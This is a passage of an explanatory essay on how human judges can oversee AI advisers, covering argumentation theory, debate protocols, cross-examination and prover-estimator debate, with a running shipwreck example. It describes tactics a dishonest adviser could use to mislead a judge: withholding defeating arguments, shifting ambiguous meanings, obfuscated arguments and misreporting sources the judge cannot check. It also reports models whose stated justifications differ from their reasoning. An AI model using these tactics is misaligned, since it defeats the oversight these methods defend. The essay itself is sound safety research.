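In another test by Favero and colleagues, picking useful questions was harder than writing them. A perfect selector would have ended up with 93.5% useful questions, so the eight candidates usually included three good ones. The small model that did the selecting reached 59.3%, little better than the 55.9% from choosing at random. A judge with a long list of critical questions and only three lookups also has to pick which questions to check.

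### Systems that answer them

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, September 2026) presents a protocol for scoring models' replies to critical questions. Nine models gave their views on 200 moral dilemmas in which no option is clearly right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the main scheme in each argument, choosing mostly from a list of 13, and rewrote that scheme's questions to fit the dilemma. The model being tested then answered them.

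Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored the answers on whether the claims were acceptable, relevant, and enough to support the conclusion. The models agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed on any of these measures, and people decided the cases where they disagreed.

Every model had a failure rate below 0.5% on relevance. Most failures were answers that did not give enough reason for the conclusion. This fits the worry about fluent answers, since a judge who checks only that a reply addresses the question will pass nearly everything.

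The overall failure rate ranged from 1.0% for GPT-5.4 to 54.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Defences with weak grounds were about as long as those with strong grounds but hedged more, with words such as "might" and "perhaps" making up 1.34% of the text, compared with 0.88%. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring does not distinguish justified qualifications from evasive ones. In the ship example, an honest adviser would say that the surveyor might have seen the forward plate from outside. A judge who scored answers the same way could prefer an adviser who asserted that the surveyor had.

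Henselmans and colleagues also compared the reasoning a model produced before its verdict with the justification it gave the user. For each of the eight models they could compare, the reasoning and the justification used different schemes in at least 20% of the dilemmas. A single model did all the labelling, so some of this difference may come from inconsistent labels. To the extent that the difference is real, critical questions test the argument an adviser presents, which may not be the one that led to its conclusion.

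### Keeping a record of unanswered questions

*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, July 2026) proposes a standard format for recording an AI system's reasoning. Each record includes the claim, its argumentation scheme, the evidence, the objections, what is missing and a verdict. Under the proposal, a system must write this record before it saves a memory or approves a plan. If decisive evidence is unavailable, the system must not treat the claim as accepted.

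The format also marks whether the author stated each part of an argument, the author supplied it when asked, or the evaluator filled it in. In the ship's case, if nobody had written that the moisture came through a crack, the judge could see from the record that the evaluator had filled in this step.

One TRACE score is the share of applicable critical questions that have answers. A defence of the certificate that answered five of the six would score 83%, even if the missing answer was the one about how the surveyor examined the plate. The judge would learn more from the list of unanswered questions than from the percentage. Chang and Chang present TRACE as a format and make no claim about performance. Their main example, a search-and-rescue plan during a flood, is an illustration, not an experiment.

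### Whether critical questions make judges more accurate

None of this work shows that they do. The shared task measured whether questions were useful, but nobody had to answer them or reach a verdict. The September 2026 protocol scored the answers, but its dilemmas had no correct verdict to mark a judge against. In *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (2025), which supplied the shared task's data, Calvo Figueras and Agerri leave the effects on human users and automated systems to future work.

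The hidden-story experiments would be a suitable way to test whether critical questions help judges. Some judges could receive the critical questions for each argument while others got the same number of turns without them, and the experimenters could compare both groups' judgments with the known answers. A third group could receive generic prompts such as "What is missing?", to show whether the schemes help more than a reminder to be critical.

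A list of critical questions might not help the judge. The judge could still be swayed by a true but irrelevant answer, as the smaller judge was in the experiment with invented continents. For example, the judge could ask whether the surveyor was qualified, hear that he was, and never ask how he examined the forward plate.

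## Defeasible inference and the evidence that can overturn it

Critical questions prompt a judge to look for defeaters, the information that can overturn an inference. They do not show how to combine the defeaters the judge finds, for example when the certificate is a reason to doubt that the captain knew and the yard invoice is a reason to doubt the certificate. They also do not show when the judge has heard enough to trust a verdict. Philosophers and computer scientists have fairly precise answers to both problems, provided that somebody has already listed the arguments.

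### Why a good argument can lose its conclusion

Suppose every officer signed the log on 2 May and the captain is an officer. It follows that the captain signed the log. As long as both premises are true, nothing on any other page can make the conclusion false. Logicians call this kind of inference monotonic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives the condition as follows, where Γ and Δ are sets of premises and *p* is a conclusion:

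If Γ ⊨ *p*, then Γ ∪ Δ ⊨ *p*.

A conclusion that follows deductively from some premises still follows when more premises are added. A judge who knows that the premises of a deductive argument are true can therefore ignore the rest of the file.

Defeasible inference is non-monotonic, meaning that adding a premise can remove the conclusion. The philosopher John Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, gives the example of someone who has seen many swans, all white, and concludes that all swans are white. After seeing a black swan in Australia, this person has to give up the conclusion but can still believe that the earlier swans were white. Similarly, new evidence can overturn a judge's conclusion even if every quotation behind it was accurate.

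Courts face the same difficulty. A claim can meet the standard definition of a contract and still fail because of an exceptional circumstance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the judge has only the facts the two parties present.

Pollock adds that a conclusion can be overturned without new information, because someone who thinks longer about the same premises may find a defeater in them. A judge who has read the mate's whole sentence has already seen the remark about the heat, but may not realise at first that it matters. So it is worth rereading the quotations already in the transcript before using a lookup.

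### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater, like the black swan, is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater, like the yard invoice, only weakens the link between the evidence and the conclusion. In his example, an observer infers that an object is red because it looks red, then learns that red lights are shining on it. Red light can make objects of other colours look red, so the object's appearance is no longer good evidence of its colour. But the light is no reason to think the object isn't red, because red objects look red in red light too.

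In the ship's case, a letter in which the captain told his wife that the hull was sound would rebut the claim that he knew of the crack. The mate's remark about the heat undercuts it. In hot weather, moisture is a poor sign of a crack, but the heat does not make a crack less likely. A judge who treats every successful objection as evidence for the other side will get such cases wrong. Once an undercutter has removed an adviser's only reason, the judge should return to whatever seemed likely before hearing it.

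Rebuttal works in both directions. If Jones says it is raining and Smith, who is equally reliable, says it is not, each report is a reason to reject the other. Pollock thinks a listener in a windowless room should then believe neither. Undercutting normally works in only one direction. Red lights shining on an object are a reason to distrust its appearance, but its appearance is no reason to doubt that the lights are red.

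### How cheaply a judge can check an undercutter

An undercutter is often easy to check because one quotation can establish it. To rebut the claim that the captain knew, an adviser usually has to argue about the captain's state of mind, and each step of that argument invites objections. Undercutting the certificate takes only one fact about how the surveyor worked, which is stated in seven words on the invoice. A tool can match those words, and the judge can read them in context with one lookup.

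A rebuttal can be just as short, as the black swan example shows, and a short undercutter may depend on a further claim. In another of Pollock's examples, an ornithologist named Herbert says that not all swans are white, and Simon says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark undercuts Herbert's testimony only if Simon is reliable, so the judge must now assess a second witness.

The mate's remark about the heat is a harder case. One quotation shows that he made it, and another might confirm that 1 May was hot, but neither shows how much the heat matters. Pollock's account of reasoning from frequencies explains what is missing. If most Fs are Gs, learning that something is an F is a defeasible reason to believe it is a G. To undercut that reason, an opponent has to show that the thing is also an H, and that the proportion of Gs is different among Fs that are H.

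Here F is a weeping plate, G is a cracked plate and H is a plate in hot weather. The quotation gives H but not the proportion, and "every plate weeps" is probably an exaggeration. If every plate had been equally damp, the mate would also have had little reason to single out the forward one.

An undercutter is easy to establish when the inference depends on a particular event, such as the surveyor entering the hold, and a quotation shows that the event did not happen. When the inference depends on how often one thing accompanies another, a quotation can raise a doubt but seldom shows how serious the doubt is.

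### Dung's argumentation frameworks

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, set out to make precise the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. He ignores the content of arguments and keeps only the information about which ones attack which. An argumentation framework is a pair (*AR*, *attacks*), where *AR* is a set of arguments and *attacks* is a set of ordered pairs of them. The ship's file yields four arguments:

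- **A:** The captain knew of the crack, since the mate told him that the forward plate was weeping.
- **B:** The surveyor passed the hull, so it had no visible crack for the captain to know about. B attacks A.
- **C:** Nobody entered the forward hold that day, so the surveyor's word is a poor guide to the forward plate. C attacks B.
- **D:** In heat every plate weeps, so the weeping told the captain nothing about a crack. D attacks A.

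An argument is acceptable with respect to a set *S* if, for every argument that attacks it, some member of *S* attacks that attacker. Let *F*(*S*) be the set of all arguments that are acceptable with respect to *S*. The empty set has no members to attack an attacker, so *F*(∅) contains exactly the arguments that nothing attacks. Applying *F* again adds the arguments that these defend. If there are finitely many arguments, repeating this until nothing changes gives the grounded extension, which is the smallest set for which *F*(*S*) = *S*. Every framework has exactly one grounded extension, and it represents what a sceptical reasoner would accept.

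| Arguments disclosed | *F*(∅) | *F*(*F*(∅)) | Grounded extension | Verdict on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | {A} | {A} | {A} | Accepted |
| A, B | {B} | {B} | {B} | Rejected |
| A, B, C | {C} | {A, C} | {A, C} | Accepted |
| A, B, C, D | {C, D} | {C, D} | {C, D} | Rejected |

When the judge has A, B and C, only C has no attacker. C attacks B, which is A's only attacker, so A is accepted at the second application. If D is added, A is not accepted, even though C still attacks B, because D also attacks A and nothing attacks D.

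The verdict reverses each time, although every quotation is accurate and nobody has withdrawn anything. An adviser who wants the judge to accept A therefore has a reason to stop before D.

"Rejected" here means that some member of the grounded extension attacks A. Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin also use the label "undecided" in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, for cases where the reasoner should abstain. Pollock treats rebuttal as mutual attack. If A and B were the only arguments and attacked each other, neither would be free of attackers, so the grounded extension would be empty and A would be undecided. The other three verdicts would stay the same.

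Rejecting A does not establish that the captain was ignorant of the crack. When all four arguments are disclosed, the judge rejects both A and B. The remaining two are undercutters, and neither is a reason to believe that he knew or that he did not.

### What the advisers have to disclose

The verdict on A depends only on A, its attackers, their attackers and so on. This follows from a property called directionality, which Baroni and Giacomin (2007), in *On principle-based evaluation of extension-based argumentation semantics*, proposed as a test for methods of evaluating arguments. Van der Torre and Vesic (2017), in *The Principle-Based Approach to Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, define a set *U* as unattacked if no argument outside *U* attacks a member of *U*. A method σ, which assigns one or more extensions *E* to each framework *AF*, is directional if for every unattacked set *U*

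σ(*AF* restricted to *U*) = {*E* ∩ *U* : *E* ∈ σ(*AF*)}.

Under the grounded method, evaluating *U* alone gives the same results as evaluating everything and then looking only at *U*.

The smallest unattacked set that contains A consists of A and every argument from which a chain of attacks leads to A. A judge who has all of these arguments will reach the same verdict on A as someone with the whole file. If one is missing, the verdicts may differ. The set {A, B, C} is not unattacked, because D attacks A from outside it.

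The judge may still reach the right verdict by luck. The advisers could disclose A with any of eight combinations of B, C and D, and five of these lead the judge to reject A, the same verdict as with the full set. The other three all omit D.

Some other methods lack this property. One uses stable extensions, which are sets of arguments that do not attack each other but attack every argument outside the set, and some frameworks have none. In an example from Pollock, Robert says that the elephant beside him looks pink, but Robert becomes unreliable around pink elephants. The argument that the elephant is pink therefore defeats itself. If the ship's file contained this argument and nothing else attacked it, there would be no stable extension, and the judge would get no verdict on the captain even though the argument is unrelated to him. The grounded method would leave the elephant argument undecided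 and give the same verdict on A as before.

A judge needs more disclosure to accept A than to reject it. One surviving attacker is enough to reject A, so a judge who relies on attacker D needs to know only D and whatever bears on D. To accept A, the judge has to know that every attacker fails. Either way, the judge eventually reaches an argument that nobody has attacked, and has to know that the file contains no attack on it.

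It may also be unclear which side an argument helps. *Graduality in Argumentation* (2011) calls an argument an attacker of A if a chain of an odd number of attacks leads from it to A, and a defender if the number is even. One argument can be both. C defends A by attacking B, but C would also attack A if the same cargo was already covering the forward plate on 1 May, because then the mate may not have seen the plate from inside either.

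### Argument games

A judge can follow an argument without drawing the whole framework. In an argument game, a proponent defends a claim against an opponent, and the rules tie the result to the grounded extension. Caminada and Podlaszewski, in *Grounded Semantics as Persuasion Dialogue*, showed that an argument belongs to the grounded extension exactly when the proponent can persuade a maximally sceptical opponent. In that game the proponent sometimes needed the opponent's cooperation to win. Caminada, in *A Discussion Protocol for Grounded Semantics (proofs)*, removed this flaw in a version with four moves:

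- **Claim:** The proponent asserts that an argument has to be accepted.
- **Doubt:** The opponent names an attacker of the latest claim still in dispute.
- **Concede:** The opponent accepts a claim after retracting every attacker of it.
- **Retract:** The opponent gives up a doubt after conceding an argument that attacks it.

With only A, B and C available, the proponent claims A, the opponent raises B, and the proponent replies with C. Nothing attacks C, so the opponent concedes C, retracts B and concedes A. The proponent wins in six moves, two for each argument. If D is also available, the opponent can raise it after retracting B. The proponent has no reply and loses. The proponent also loses if the discussion becomes circular, because the proponent has the burden of proof.

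Since the opponent must attack the latest claim still in dispute, the judge can follow one line of attack and reply to its end before another begins. The number of moves grows linearly with the number of arguments the proponent needs to settle, whereas in an older game it can grow exponentially. If the proponent wins once, the claim belongs to the grounded extension, but a single loss doesn't prove that the claim falls outside it, because the proponent may have chosen a bad reply when a good one was available.

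These guarantees hold only if the game includes every relevant attack. Software that has the complete framework can stop an opponent from conceding A too early, but a judge who cannot see the file cannot. If the opponent has overlooked the remark about the heat, the game ends after six moves with A accepted, and the transcript looks just like one from a sound victory.

In a consultancy, the judge could play the opponent and raise doubts based on the critical questions. Caminada has a similar use in mind, in which people question a computer's advice and see whether the computer can answer their objections.

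### Deciding whether an attack succeeds

Dung's method starts from a list of attacks, so someone must already have decided that C attacks B. That depends on exactly what B claims. Suppose the captain's defender rewrites B to say that the certificate reassured the captain, who then thought no more about the weeping plate. B is now about what the captain believed, so the unopened hold is irrelevant unless he knew about it. C no longer attacks B, and the judge should reject A even if D is wrong.

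Structured frameworks help by dividing arguments into parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three forms of attack in one such framework, Henry Prakken's ASPIC+. An argument can rebut another by contradicting its conclusion, undermine it by contradicting a premise, or undercut it by casting doubt on the inference. A judge could require the opponent to name the part under attack. An opponent who used the invoice against the rewritten B would struggle to do so, and the judge could notice this from the transcript alone.

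A structured framework can still contain bad arguments and bad attacks. Van der Torre and Vesic point out that ASPIC+ leaves room for counterintuitive or even absurd theories. The judge still has to assess the part under attack, although naming that part makes the task clearer.

The judge can at least work out which attacks matter most. Of the three attacks in the full framework, only D's attack on A would reverse the verdict if removed, so the judge should concentrate on whether heat explains the weeping. Rienstra, Sakama and colleagues (2020) study this kind of sensitivity in *A Principle-based Robustness Analysis of Admissibility-based Argumentation Semantics*, classifying seven methods by what happens to their results when someone adds or removes an attack.

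### Arguments of different strength

Dung's framework also treats a rumour and a sworn statement alike. One remedy is to rank the arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Vreeswijk with adding preferences that can depend on, for example, the number of steps in an argument or the reliability of its rules. A preference for official certificates over inferences from damp plates could explain why B attacks A but not vice versa.

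Pollock measures strength with numbers. An argument is as strong as its weakest premise or inference. If its strength is *x* and its only defeater has strength *y*, the conclusion keeps a strength of *x* − *y*, or zero if *y* is at least as large as *x*. This formula follows from three assumptions:

- Without a defeater, the conclusion keeps its full strength.
- A defeater that is at least as strong reduces it to zero.
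- Raising both strengths by the same amount makes no difference.

The third assumption does most of the work, and Pollock adopts it mainly because it settles cases that weaker assumptions leave open.

He had previously held that a defeater too weak to defeat an argument has no effect on it, but lottery cases changed his mind. It is reasonable to conclude that ticket 1 will lose if every other ticket is over 100,000 times as likely to win, but that conclusion seems less secure if the others are only about ten times as likely. Similarly, if a defeater D is only slightly weaker than an argument A, a judge who accepts A should have little confidence in A.

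Quantitative bipolar frameworks give each argument an initial strength and let arguments support as well as attack each other. Suppose that each attacker of strength *s* multiplies the strength of its target by 1 − *s*, and that the initial strengths are 0.6 for A, 0.8 for B, 0.9 for C and 0.5 for D. Adding B lowers A's strength to 0.12, adding C raises it to about 0.55, and adding D lowers it to about 0.28. A's strength falls and rises in the same pattern as Dung's verdicts, but it ends above zero, so the judge still has some reason to believe A.

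The judge still needs disclosure when arguments are weighted. According to *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (2025), in a broad family of weighted methods an argument can affect another only if a path leads from the first to the second. The judge again needs every argument with a path to A, which now includes supporters as well as attackers. *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* (2024) warns that this restriction would fail for a method that let an argument's strength depend on what it attacks or supports.

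Somebody also has to choose the initial strengths. The 0.5 for D represents how far heat accounts for a weeping plate, which the log does not show. If the judge let an adviser choose this number, the adviser would decide much of the case.

### Weak reasons that add up

Suppose the file also shows that the crew pumped more than usual on 2 May and that the carpenter asked for caulking, the material that seals a ship's seams. Like the weeping, both have possible innocent explanations. If nothing answered those explanations, Dung's method would reject each of the three arguments against the captain separately. But the three signs may be hard to explain away together. If each sign is twice as likely when the captain knew as when he did not, and the signs are independent, they raise a judge's odds that he knew from even to 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%.

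Pollock doubts that reasons for belief add up in this way. Two people who report that a president has been assassinated seem more convincing than one, but this depends on how people behave. Agreement strengthens a report if people speak independently, and weakens it if they tend to back each other up only when they are lying. Pollock would treat the two reports as a single reason with its own probability. When there are two separate arguments for a conclusion, he gives it the strength of the better one. He accepts a limited form of addition for defeaters, since several that are individually too weak can sometimes defeat an argument together.

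His example is a good objection to adding up reasons mechanically, but the judge can still combine them after asking whether they share an origin. If the mate ordered both the pumping and the caulking because of the same damp plate, the three signs give little more evidence than one, and the odds are closer to 2 to 1, or 67%. A framework with support links would count the mate's worry three times unless somebody noticed the connection.

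The judge could ask the adviser to present the three signs as one argument and to state that they are independent. An opponent could then undercut the argument with one quotation, such as a note on the carpenter's request that reads "for the plate the mate reported yesterday".

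## Long chains of reasoning and checking a single step

A judge can read the four arguments about the captain in a minute, but some claims about the file depend on far more steps than anyone would follow. Suppose the file includes a pump record with 256 readings from the days before the ship sailed, and an adviser claims that the crew made 9,600 pump strokes in total. The judge cannot look up every reading, but can still test the total by examining one step if an opponent has read the record.

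### Halving a long argument

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this method in *AI safety via debate*, where AI systems are trained by having two of them argue before a human judge. The proposal depends on their claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they acknowledge that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting.

For the pump record, the adviser states one total for the first 128 readings and another for the last 128. The judge checks that the two add up to 9,600. If 9,600 is wrong, at least one of the half totals must be wrong too, and the opponent points to one that is wrong. The adviser then splits that half in the same way. After eight splits they are arguing about a single reading, which the judge looks up. A record with a million readings would take only 20 splits.

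A debate can be this short because it follows one line of argument and ignores the rest. In another example from Irving and colleagues, one debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither lists the other pros and cons of the two places. The outcome is evidence about the arguments they skipped only if both debaters made their strongest arguments. Similarly, a novice can learn which of two Go professionals is probably better by watching them finish a game.

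Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to describe how far this could go. Let *H* be a quick check that the judge can perform on a question *q*. A single adviser can establish claims of the form "there is an *x* that passes the check", which make up the class NP. If an opponent may reply with *y*, the claim becomes

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*),

meaning that the adviser has a move that survives every reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play settles every problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve all such problems.

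### Cross-examination

Halving takes many exchanges. In cross-examination, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues analysed in February 2026, one side writes out every intermediate value at once and the other points to a single faulty step. For the pump record, the adviser would write 256 running totals, including these:

| Reading | Strokes | Running total, according to the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 136 | 41 | 5,100 |
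| 137 | 35 | 5,175 |
| 138 | 38 | 5,213 |

The opponent points to reading 137. The judge adds 35 to 5,100, gets 5,135 and rules against the adviser. Every later total is also wrong by 40, but the opponent would lose by pointing to reading 138, because its total of 5,213 follows from the line above it.

The formal version uses a Boolean circuit, a network of gates that each turn two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The adviser claims that the circuit's final output is 0 and writes down a value for every gate. The opponent either accepts this or names a gate. The judge rules for the opponent if the value written for that gate does not follow from the values written for its inputs, or if it is the final gate and the adviser has written 1 there. Otherwise the adviser wins.

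Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the Debate Query Complexity of a function *f*, written DQC(*f*), as the smallest number of bits that a judge has to read to decide *f* correctly, however the dishonest side plays. The bits can come from the transcript or from the source. Cross-examination gives the bound

DQC(*f*) ≤ log₂(size) + 3,

where the size is the number of gates. With a million gates, the judge reads about 20 bits to learn which gate the opponent has named, then one bit for its output and two for its inputs. That makes 23 bits, although the adviser has written a million. A billion gates would require about 33.

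The same method can shorten the judge's own work. In an ordinary debate, the judge reads the whole transcript and works out who won. Instead, the adviser can write out each step of that working and the opponent can point to a mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that

PSPACE/poly = {*f* : DQC(*f*) ≤ O(log *n*)},

where *n* is the length of the source in bits. In plain words, if debate can efficiently settle a question before a judge who reads everything, it can also do so before one who reads very little. Each doubling of the source adds at most a fixed number of bits to the judge's reading limit. The "/poly" means that the judge may use a reference table of moderate length, prepared in advance for all sources of a given length.

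The bound on how many queries a judge needs depends on the number of gates in the judge's procedure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit source needs only about 20 queries, however complex the problem, which is too optimistic as a general figure. If the number of gates grew with the square of the source's length, the bound for a million-bit source would be 43 queries. That is still very little reading, but nobody has shown that debates between real language models come close to it, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this as an open problem.

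### Access to the disputed place

The adviser could also have misreported reading 137 as 75 strokes. The addition would then be correct, and the judge could find the error only by checking the pump record. Cross-examination therefore works for a judge without the source only if the judge, or a trusted tool, can check the disputed part of it. A quotation tool that returns the line for reading 137 would be enough.

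Irving and colleagues let debaters reveal small parts of a source that is too large to show, on the explicit condition that those parts are genuine. A debate about whether a coin landed heads is useless if the coin stays hidden. In a small experiment, two programs argued about which digit an image showed, and a third program judged them from a few revealed pixels. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

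The judge may need to read only one place but must be able to read any place that could matter. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show this with a counting argument. If each bit the judge reads determines where to look next, a judge who reads *ℓ* bits can reach fewer than 2^*ℓ* places across all possible debates. If the right answer depends on every bit of the source and the judge can never reach one of them, changing that bit would change the right answer but not the verdict. So for an *n*-bit source, *ℓ* must be at least log₂ *n*. In the ship's case, an adviser could misreport any reading on a photographed page that the quotation tool cannot search, without being caught.

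The disputed point may lie outside the document. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes two AI systems arguing about a large change to a program. The reviewer claims that one function gives a wrong result, and the dispute narrows to how a library function behaves. The programmer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge can settle this by checking the version number, without understanding the program.

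### What the method assumes about steps and judges

Gates and addition follow exact rules, but a claim like "a plate that weeps in hot weather is probably sound" does not, so an adviser can wait for an objection before deciding what "probably" or "sound" meant. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, report that dishonest debaters used ambiguity this way in debates between people. Their remedy, designed for AI debaters, is to save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement and let the opponent question that copy later. The copy has no information about which part of the argument the opponent attacked, so it cannot adjust its meaning to suit. They call this cross-examination too, although its purpose is to settle what a statement meant. A judge dealing with human advisers could ask for definitions before the opponent replies.

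An adviser who misleads with true statements, as with the weeping plate and the cracked hull, gives the opponent no false statement to point to. Barnes and Christiano also let debaters dispute whether the steps, taken together, favour the answer. The missing link between the steps and the answer then becomes a step that the judge can examine.

The judge must also be right about the step the debate ends on. This is easy with three bits. In the physics debates that Barnes and Christiano studied, a partly expanded honest argument already had around 30 steps, and the two sides sometimes ended up disagreeing only about whether a step was certain or 96% likely. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable to expect. People also make systematic errors, and asking more people does not remove them.

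A judge can reach the correct verdict without finding the real mistake. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most experiments record only whether the judge accepted or rejected a solution. If an opponent persuaded a careless judge by pointing to reading 138, the verdict would be right for the wrong reason, and the same judge might reject a correct total next time. Recchia and colleagues assembled long solutions in five fields, including medicine and coding, in which experts annotated the errors, so that researchers can check whether a critic has found the actual flaw. On some of these tasks, experts did better than the best models of early 2025.

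### Obfuscated arguments

Cross-examination also works only if the honest side can find the error. In the PSPACE results, it always can, because both debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano found that when computing power is limited, a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong but in which neither can find the mistake. They call this an obfuscated argument.

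They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. A computer can quickly show that the number has prime factors, but nobody knows a fast way to find them. A dishonest debater denies that it has any and splits this denial into two claims, that there is no prime factor below some number *X* and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but cannot tell which. The dishonest debater can split each claim again in the same way, and almost every small range that the judge checks will contain no factor.

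The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the proof behind the honest side's test must contain an error somewhere. The judge then sees two long arguments, each with an opponent who insists that some step is wrong but cannot say which. Checking steps at random seldom helps, because nearly every step of the dishonest argument will pass, as will every step of the honest one.

In this example, the honest debater might persuade the judge that an error in a short proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. Barnes and Christiano therefore rely more on their physics questions, such as one about a ball on a string. For these questions, they could build dishonest arguments that looked much like honest ones, and they saw no easy way to find the flaw without going through every step. These were exploratory debates between people, so they show that the problem can occur but not how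 often it would between trained AI systems.

The problem should be mild for most claims about the ship's file, because an opponent can compare every cited entry with the file, and the work grows only with the number of citations. It would be more serious if an adviser used a long physical calculation to argue that the moisture must have come through a crack. The opponent might be sure the result was wrong but unable to find the bad assumption among a hundred plausible ones.

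One response is to limit debate to arguments that the honest side can check in full. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. According to the later paper on prover-estimator debate, however, these protocols require debaters to write out the whole argument in a form people can judge. That rules out arguments too long for anyone to write.

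### Winning without finding the error

The 2025 paper introduced prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent no longer has to find the error. The adviser, as prover, divides a claim into subclaims. The opponent, as estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The adviser then picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. The adviser gains only if it is right about the direction, and gains more the further off the estimate was. At the last level, a human judgment replaces the opponent's estimate.

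Suppose the adviser has hidden one false subclaim among ten, and neither side can tell which it is. The opponent gives each a 90% chance of being true. The adviser will probably pick a true one, so the opponent's estimate will be only ten percentage points too low. If the adviser hides a flaw among ten more subclaims at the next level, the error shrinks to about one point. The adviser therefore gains very little, and the opponent wins without knowing where the flaw is.

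An opponent could try to defeat a sound argument by giving every subclaim a low probability. An honest adviser who knows the answers can then pick a subclaim that the opponent has badly underrated and collect the reward. This works only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities cannot greatly change the conclusion's probability. If a sound argument needs many doubtful subclaims to all be true, and there is no more stable argument for the same conclusion, the adviser loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because their protocol cannot distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one.

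The protection against dishonest advisers holds on average over many questions, so a dishonest adviser may still win on a particular one. The work the proof requires of the opponent also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each level, so that number has to stay small.

### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) turns stability into a rule the opponent can enforce. The adviser divides the claim into subclaims and states which are true. If the opponent shows that the conclusion depends too much on individual subclaims, the adviser loses. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities set by the rule below, and the debate continues on it.

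In their example, an adviser claims that most of the published papers on a question support some assumption. If the adviser says two-thirds do but there is in fact no majority, at least a sixth of all the papers must be misreported. Checking one of the supposedly supportive papers at random will then reveal a misreported one at least a quarter of the time (1/6 ÷ 2/3). If the adviser says 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, one misreported paper is enough to make the conclusion false, and the opponent would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

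They measure this with fractional block sensitivity, written *ρ*. Each subclaim gets a weight of zero or more, chosen so that any set of subclaims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. *ρ* is the smallest possible sum of the weights. If the conclusion is false and the opponent picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight in that smallest sum, the chance of picking a false one is at least 1/*ρ*. For the two-thirds majority *ρ* is 4, and for 50 of 99 it is 50. When a conclusion needs all *n* of its subclaims to be true, *ρ* is *n*, so a single error is hardest to find in an argument of this form.

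With *d* levels of subclaims, one run of the debate exposes a false conclusion with probability at least 1/*ρ*^*d*. For *ρ* = 4 and three levels, this is 1/64, and about 190 runs give a 95% chance of exposing it. Checking every claim at the bottom level could take 99³, or about 970,000, judgments. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it treats human judgments as a black box, meaning that it can use any judgment it requests but not information about how people reach them.

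Even 190 runs are too many for a judge with three lookups. Such a judge could use the three lookups on one level of a two-thirds majority and would expose a false claim at least 58% of the time. The opponent only has to know how the argument is structured, not which subclaim is false, so a judge in a consultancy could do the sampling without an opponent.

We can also use *ρ* to compare arguments about the ship. To get from "weeping" to "the captain knew of the crack", an adviser had to add four assumptions, all of which must hold, so *ρ* = 4. This is no worse than the *ρ* for the two-thirds majority. An argument that needs 20 assumptions has *ρ* = 20.

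### Chains of probable steps

All of these methods look for a false step, but a chain of defeasible inferences can be weak without containing an obviously bad one. If 20 independent steps are each 95% reliable, the chance that they all hold is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

The opponent in a cross-examination may have no single step worth challenging. If an argument has 20 independent steps, each 95% likely to be correct, at least one will be wrong 64% of the time. But the judge will find whichever step the opponent names 95% likely and side with the adviser. A valid deductive chain from true premises does not have this weakness, however long it is.

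The 36% is the chance that every step in the chain holds, but the conclusion could still be true for some other reason if one fails. The figure also assumes that the steps are independent. The chance could be as high as 95% if the steps tend to hold or fail together, or as low as zero if no two ever fail together. For 20 independent steps to all hold 95% of the time, each would have to be about 99.7% reliable, and few inferences from a ship's log are that reliable.

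A judge can ask the adviser for a probability for each step and for the whole chain. The opponent can then object to the overall figure, or to the assumption that the steps are independent, without claiming that any single step is faulty. The opponent should also be allowed to split a step, since an adviser can make a chain look shorter by merging several inferences into one sentence.

Arranging the same evidence differently can matter more than improving any one step. If a conclusion needed only 11 of the 20 independent claims to be true, the chance that fewer than 11 were true would be about one in 90 million. Real evidence is rarely this independent, but an adviser with several separate signs of a crack has a much stronger case than one whose signs each depend on the one before.

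### What a correct verdict leaves open

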